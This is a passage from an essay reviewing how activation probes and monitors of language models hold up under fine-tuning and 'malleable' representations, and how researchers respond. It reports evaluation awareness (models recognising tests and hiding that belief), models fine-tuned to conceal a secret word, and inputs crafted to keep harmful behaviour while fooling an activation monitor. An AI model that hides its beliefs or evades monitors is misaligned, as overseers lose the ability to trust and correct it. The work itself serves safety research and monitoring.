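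The models soon stopped producing the deleted expressions. To see whether they still understood them, Luo and colleagues replaced an expression in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the activations. The activations stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude longer than the models had taken to stop producing the expressions. During that time, the models could still use a deleted expression in the context to predict what came next. Both abilities eventually declined.

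The two changes have different causes. The optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. Over t steps, a weight moves about ηt if the steps all go the same way, but only about η√t if their signs are random. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and to 1/η² for random noise.

Tripling the learning rate should then speed up a change threefold if a steady push drives it and ninefold if noise does. Luo and colleagues found that the output changed as expected for a steady push and the representation as expected for noise. In another test, they changed the loss so that it stopped penalizing expressions that were already unlikely enough, and the representation decayed just as before. This slow drift resembles the random walk that Braun and colleagues imposed on a linear network, except that here ordinary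 training produces it and the representation gets worse.

A model trained on English and French behaved similarly. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representation of French declined only after that. Before the decline, a little French text brought the language back immediately, but afterwards relearning was much harder. In larger models that write code, the researchers saw this delay between losing the behavior and losing the representation only in some cases.

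This long stability is compatible with the failures of frozen probes after low-compute fine-tuning, because Luo and colleagues compared two activations from the same version of the model. If fine-tuning moves both activations in the same way, they stay alike, but a probe fitted before the fine-tuning no longer fits either. Their result agrees with Duan's finding that refitted probes recovered nearly everything.

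A model that has stopped producing something dangerous may therefore still represent it for a long time, and a monitor could detect it with a refitted probe. After much longer training on narrow data, the representation may be gone too.

### Rechecking, realigning and refitting

After any fine-tuning, a developer should retest each probe on labelled examples and check the false alarm rate as well as the AUC. After quantization, a spot check is probably enough. If there are too many probes to test at once, the developer can use properties known before the update to predict which are most at risk, as Duan shows. For a kind of update that Duan's predictor had not seen, its ranking correlated at 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For an unfamiliar model, the advantage almost disappeared (0.67 against 0.64).

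If the AUC has held but false alarms have risen, moving the threshold is enough. If the AUC has fallen, the developer can either realign the activations or refit the probe. Realigning requires the old model and some unlabelled text, and one map can repair every probe at the same layer. But the developer still needs labels to check whether the realignment worked. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which uses unlabelled text to move probes between different models, found that better alignment of the activations does not mean better transfer of the probe.

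A few hundred labelled examples are often enough to fit a linear probe, so a developer who has them can refit the probe. Realigning is most useful when the original training data are no longer available, or when a model is still changing and its probes need repair every few hundred steps. If a refitted probe also fails, the developer can still try other layers or non-linear readers.

A developer can take some precautions before the training starts. Luo and colleagues found that penalising movement away from the original weights delayed or prevented the loss of the representation, without slowing the change in behaviour. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, could make the representation disappear sooner. A developer who already has several versions of a model could also fit one probe to all of them, as Rule and colleagues did with several days of recordings from the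 same mouse.

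## The argument that malleable representations defeat interpretability

Retesting a probe after every round of training protects a developer against changes that have an obvious cause. According to the argument from malleability, this is not enough, because a network's activity can also change when nobody has a reason to check. The argument has four premises:

1. One behaviour is compatible with many patterns of activation.
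2. Researchers fit a reader on a sample of these patterns.
3. Other patterns can arise when the model is in use.
4. On those patterns, the reader's verdict need not track the concept.

If all four hold, the reader is unreliable when such patterns arise. The 2024 study that called neural representations highly malleable found that people can craft inputs for which a model still behaves harmfully while its activations look harmless to a monitor.

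High average accuracy does not rebut this argument, because unfamiliar patterns can be rare overall but common among the cases that matter. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful and a reader catches 90 of them. If half of the harmful requests start to produce patterns that the reader always misses, it catches only 45, but its overall accuracy falls by less than 0.005 percentage points.

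Some alignment researchers draw a stronger conclusion from the same evidence. They dispute that one can precisely explain an AI system's behaviour by analysing its computational structure and decomposing it into causal parts. Their argument combines malleability with self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate for a removed component. They argue that if both the activations and the computational route can vary while the behaviour stays the same, one cannot attribute the behaviour to a particular direction or layer. They call this the multiple realizability of neural computations and conclude that it limits what causal-mechanistic explanation can do for safety, however good the methods for reading activations become.

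### Multiple realizability in philosophy

The term comes from the philosophy of mind. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical to one type of brain state, because creatures with very different nervous systems, and perhaps machines, could also be in pain. He instead defined a mental state by its functional role, which is how it relates to inputs, outputs and other internal states. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. For example, people can pay with coins, cheques or strings of shells, so a law about payments doesn't correspond to a physical law about one kind of object.

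McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, distinguish two conclusions that people draw from multiple realizability. Given some plausible further premises, it follows that psychological concepts do not reduce to physical ones, but not that studying the brain cannot help us understand the mind.

They illustrate the difference with chess. People can play chess with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so a piece doesn't need a certain shape to be a pawn. But someone who watches a game without knowing the rules can still learn from the shapes. If all the pieces in the front row look alike, they probably all move alike.

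The stronger version of the malleability argument makes a similar mistake if it infers that a representation tells us little just because the network could have represented the concept differently. If a network could represent harm in several ways, then harm is not identical to any one direction. The direction can still be excellent evidence of what this network is doing, just as a chess piece's shape is evidence of how it moves. The shape would stop being good evidence if a player swapped the pawns for other objects during the game, so we need to know whether networks change their representations in a similar way.

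Some philosophers doubt that multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor thought. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that if it were common, neuroscience could not have taught us as much about the mind as it has. McGrath and Russin reply that this argument relies on the same faulty inference. Bechtel and Mundale also objected that philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes it easy to find many brain states for each mental one. This objection is harder to dismiss, and it applies to neural networks too.

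Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger count two systems as different realisations of a function only if they perform it in different ways. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design count as one realisation, while a corkscrew with levers and one that the user simply pulls count as two. By this standard, rotating a transformer's residual stream does not produce a second realisation, because every layer still computes the same numbers from the stream.

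The stronger version of the argument is more plausible when several real mechanisms contribute to one behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that even a single system may contain several algorithms that direct it towards the same goal. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers may correctly identify a feed-forward layer that retrieves facts about Paris yet miss the other computations that contribute to the same answer.

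This makes an explanation incomplete but not impossible. If a model reaches an answer by one route on 60 percent of inputs and by another on 30 percent, an explanation that covers both routes accounts for 90 percent. If thousands of routes each handled a tiny share, listing them would explain very little. How convincing the stronger version of the argument is therefore depends on the number of routes, which can't be inferred from malleability or self-repair.

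*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. It recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several overlapping models, each suited to a different purpose. On this view, it is normal for one network to have two good descriptions. But a pluralist has to give up hope of a single complete inventory of the network's mechanisms, which would be one way to prove that none of them is dangerous.

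### How much freedom the same behaviour leaves

Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about coarse and fine descriptions applies to the claim that one behaviour is compatible with many activations. Suppose a language model computes its token scores from a vector with 4,096 entries. If the behaviour is a refusal, and refusal depends on one weighted sum of these entries, the vector can change in 4,095 perpendicular directions without affecting it. If the behaviour is the full list of probabilities for 100,000 tokens, the vector normally cannot change at all, because any change raises some tokens' scores relative to others. How much the activations can vary therefore depends on how finely the behaviour is described.

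Monitors usually look for coarse behaviours, such as helping with a harmful request, and many different activation patterns can produce the same coarse behaviour. But a model can also word harmful help in many ways, so monitors that read text face the same problem. The argument counts against activation readers in particular only if activations vary more than text does, or in ways that are harder to learn.

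The premise that representations are malleable also means different things depending on whether the weights can change. The most striking demonstrations, such as the hidden layers that drew elephants and the rotated residual streams, come from networks whose weights someone had altered. They don't establish how much activity varies during deployment, when new patterns arise in a single network with fixed weights. When the weights do change, the usual remedy is to refit the method that reads concepts from the activations.

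### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

The contravariance principle of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins suggests that the representations of networks with different weights have less freedom to differ as tasks get harder. Fewer networks of a fixed size can solve a hard task than an easy one, so any two that solve the hard task are more likely to be alike. This is one proposed reason why separately trained networks converge, though Cao and Yamins argued for it informally.

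In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant turns one network's values into the other's without losing information. Two networks are strongly aligned if their individual units also match, apart from order and scale. They prove that a ReLU between two layers can remove most of the extra difference that weak alignment seems to allow.

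Suppose network A has two units with the values x and y before the ReLU, and network B has two with the values x + y and y. The networks are weakly aligned at this layer, because one can compute either pair of values from the other. After the ReLU, A's first unit is flat for negative x and rises for positive x, so it bends at x = 0. B's units bend at x + y = 0 and at y = 0, so no weighted sum of them bends at x = 0. If A's next layer uses the bend at x = 0, B's next layer cannot be weakly aligned with it. To be aligned at both layers, B needs a unit whose value is a multiple of x.

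The argument works only for units that the network really uses, which means that the task makes the unit's value cross zero and the next layer reads the result. For two networks that are weakly aligned at neighbouring layers, Yamins and Nayebi prove that

share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m/d

where d is the number of units in A's layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of the same architecture can solve the task. A task that requires 80 used units in a layer of 100 forces at least 80 percent of the units to match. In a layer of 1,000 units, the same task guarantees a match for only 8 percent.

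A second theorem shows that if two minimal solutions to a hard enough task are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are also aligned at all the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a reason to expect artificial networks and brains to develop similar representations.

The theorems assume minimal networks, so they imply less about language models, which may have many more units than a given task requires. They also cover only layers that apply a non-linear function to each unit separately. The residual stream has no such step, so two networks' residual streams could still differ by a rotation. Even when two networks' units match perfectly, their order and scale can differ, so a probe trained on one network would need refitting for the other. Contravariance therefore weakens the claim that trained networks could represent a concept in almost any way, but it doesn't limit how one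 trained network's activity varies with its input.

### Patterns that are possible and patterns that occur

For a network with fixed weights, the argument works only if some input actually produces the activation patterns it relies on. Suppose a network turns each input x into the hidden activation (x, 2x) and outputs the value of the first unit, while a probe estimates x by halving the value of the second. The output doesn't depend on the second unit, so infinitely many activations are compatible with each output, and the probe relies entirely on the unit that could vary without affecting the output. Yet the probe is correct for every input, because changing the input never changes the second unit without changing the first.

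The argument therefore depends on which activation patterns real inputs produce. The factuality reading from Gemma's activations reversed after some conversations, but Gemma's answers changed too, and only one side result came close to showing malleability. This is weak evidence that ordinary use often produces familiar behaviour with misleading activations. The premise is more plausible when someone deliberately searches for such patterns, since their rarity then matters much less.

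That researchers fit readers on a sample is true but not distinctive. People who test a model by its behaviour also see only a sample, so the premise by itself is no reason to prefer behavioural tests. A sample can mislead in another way, however, which has nothing to do with changing activity. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. (With 1,000 tests at the usual 5 percent level, about 50 succeed by chance.)

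Probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. They also stress that several explanations may fit the data equally well, and that collecting more of the same data does not help when this happens. This problem is arguably more serious than malleability, because it would remain even if a network's activity never changed.

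### When a reader uses what the network uses

A reader's output can fail to match behaviour only if the reader relies on something that the behaviour does not depend on. In the earlier two-unit example, the probe that reads only the first unit does not rely on any such thing, so the fourth premise is false for that probe.

However, if a reader tracks only what determines the current output, its users learn nothing that they couldn't learn from the output. Monitors are most useful when the activations contain something that the model has not yet acted on, such as an unspoken belief that it is being tested. A useful reader should therefore rely on information that the model uses sooner or later. Until then, users cannot confirm the reading by checking the output.

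Some newer readers are built from an activation's effects on later layers instead of from labelled examples. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the result to read out concepts at intermediate layers. In the two-unit network, the Jacobian is (1, 0), so such a reader would give the unused unit no weight, without needing labels.

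Averaging can also hide a dependence. In the earlier example of steering that reverses, the model's preference was r·s, where r was 1 in an ordinary conversation and −1 when the model played a role. The effect of s is therefore r, which averages to 0 over equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, as it would if the model never used s.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, this revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But the J++ lens still applies one linear map per layer, so it cannot read s in opposite ways in the two settings.

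### Standards for reading a belief

To say that a reader has stopped tracking what a model believes, one first needs a reason to think that it ever did. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
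- Coherence: the readings are consistent with each other, including across rephrasings and combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: one way of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it decides what to output.

Representations can meet each of these criteria to varying degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

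High accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that identified true statements well on data without negations. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated statements, even after training the probes on some other negations.

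Researchers can test whether a probe is coherent without knowing the correct answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities a probe gives to "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, however, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be just as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

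The uniformity standard bears most directly on the factuality reader. Herrmann and Levinstein say that reversing the direction for some subjects counts as a different way of decoding, even if the model stores truth along one dimension. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's reading reversed for chakras but stayed roughly the same for general facts, so the reader fails the standard in that setting. This failure could mean that the reader never isolated a belief, rather than that beliefs are unreadable.

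Requiring that the network use a representation addresses the concern that a probe can find information the network ignores. But researchers can test the four standards only on a sample of inputs. If a representation meets them across a wide range of inputs, a surprising failure is less likely, but it could still happen on an unfamiliar input.

### Same answers without the same concept

Preserved behaviour does not show that a network still represents a concept, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two networks decide whether a whole number below 100 is divisible by 3. One divides the number by 3 and checks whether the remainder is 0, while the other looks up the answer in a stored list of 100 yes-or-no answers. The argument tends to overlook this possibility. It treats preserved behaviour as a sign that the concept is still there, and so assumes that a reader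 that stops reporting the concept must be wrong.

The two networks give the same answer to every question in this range. A reader fitted to the first can recover the remainder, which is 0, 1 or 2. The same reader fails on the second, and so does a new reader fitted to its stored answers, because "no" could mean a remainder of 1 or 2. Neither failure is a flaw in the reader, since the second network never computes a remainder. Extending the task to 102 would expose the difference between the networks. If the task ends at 99, the difference can be found only by looking inside them.

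In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour. Putnam's functional roles also include relations between internal states, so a lookup table would not count as another realisation of the division. Multiple realizability means that the same functional organisation can exist in different materials, and preserved behaviour alone does not show that the organisation is the same.

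A single language model can recall some answers and calculate others. It might recall that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to calculate 37 × 48, and a probe for carried digits should detect them only during the calculation. Similarly, a model might refuse one request because it contains a memorised phrase and another because the model has represented the likely harm. A probe that detects no representation of harm during the first refusal may be correct.

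This objection is stronger when the goal is to understand a model than when it is to monitor one. If a model gives dangerous help by reciting memorised text, a reader may correctly find that the model has not represented the danger, but the monitor has still missed a harmful output.

### How practitioners respond

Many researchers who build readers have responded by asking how well a method performs on a specific task. Neel Nanda describes this change in Google DeepMind's interpretability team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and the team also set it out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team now looks for proxy tasks, objective tasks that researchers can study today and whose results should indicate progress on problems that matter later.

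Nanda's leading example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed almost perfectly behaved in Anthropic's tests because it had recognised that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted this vector during the tests. The model then seemed to stop treating them as tests, which made the results more informative. This simple method did not require a complete account of how the model worked.

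Proxy tasks also changed the team's view of SAEs. SAEs were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had expected, but simple probes and steering vectors beat them when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. A proxy task covers only a sample of cases, so success on one does not refute the malleability argument, but it does provide a measured failure rate in place of the claim that a reader might fail. Nanda also thinks that reverse-engineering a model completely, to be certain that it contains no deception, is too narrow a goal. The stronger version of the argument is mainly an argument against the hope of achieving that goal.

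Other researchers are more optimistic about reaching a detailed understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in one early image network were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, 99 to 100 percent of them were. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis.

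In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons of open language models as detectors, without training another model to read them. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This method avoids labels but still depends on which text is sampled, because Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons partly by the passages that activated them most.

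### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbaliser, which describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from that description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor is a copy of the original model that stops at the layer under study. It receives the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

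Reinforcement learning then trains the pair to reconstruct the original as closely as possible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers score released NLAs by the fraction of variance the reconstruction explains, as they do SAEs. A description can score high without mentioning what matters. If the topic of a text accounts for 95 percent of the variance and the model's belief that it is being tested accounts for 1 percent, a description of the topic alone can score 0.95.

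Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. Training was unstable when both parts began as exact copies of the model, so developers first train them on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. An NLA may therefore learn to describe the text plausibly without describing what the model does with it.

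Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found NLAs useful in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a benchmark where automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with NLAs outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

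Activation Oracles, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025, answer questions about activations instead of describing them freely. An oracle is a copy of the monitored model, lightly fine-tuned on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said or which words came before the activation. A user can ask about a particular concern, but the method is open to the same objection as a probe, since the user's question may be unlike any in the training set.

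*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that descriptions from both kinds of tool can be incomplete or factually wrong. It also found that a decoder built on a 4-billion-parameter model could read the activations of larger models better than verbalisers built from those larger models, so a good decoder evidently does not have to be a copy of the model it reads.

These tools can still work after some changes to a model's weights. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models without retraining the NLAs, and the reconstructions got noticeably worse only for the largest model. Some of the fine-tuned models had learned to conceal a secret word. For most of these, describing the difference between their activations and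 those of the original model revealed the word.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities too. For years its main aim was to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a shift towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring and investigating why models misbehave. These investigations often depend on finding which parts of the context drove a model's decision, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. Other companies' models also need monitors that read activations. Lindsey cites a report by OpenAI that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

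A monitor with known gaps can still be worth running alongside others. If a monitor that reads a model's text catches 80 percent of harmful actions and one that reads its activations catches 60 percent, the two together catch 92 percent when their misses are independent. They catch only 80 percent if the activation monitor misses everything the text monitor misses.
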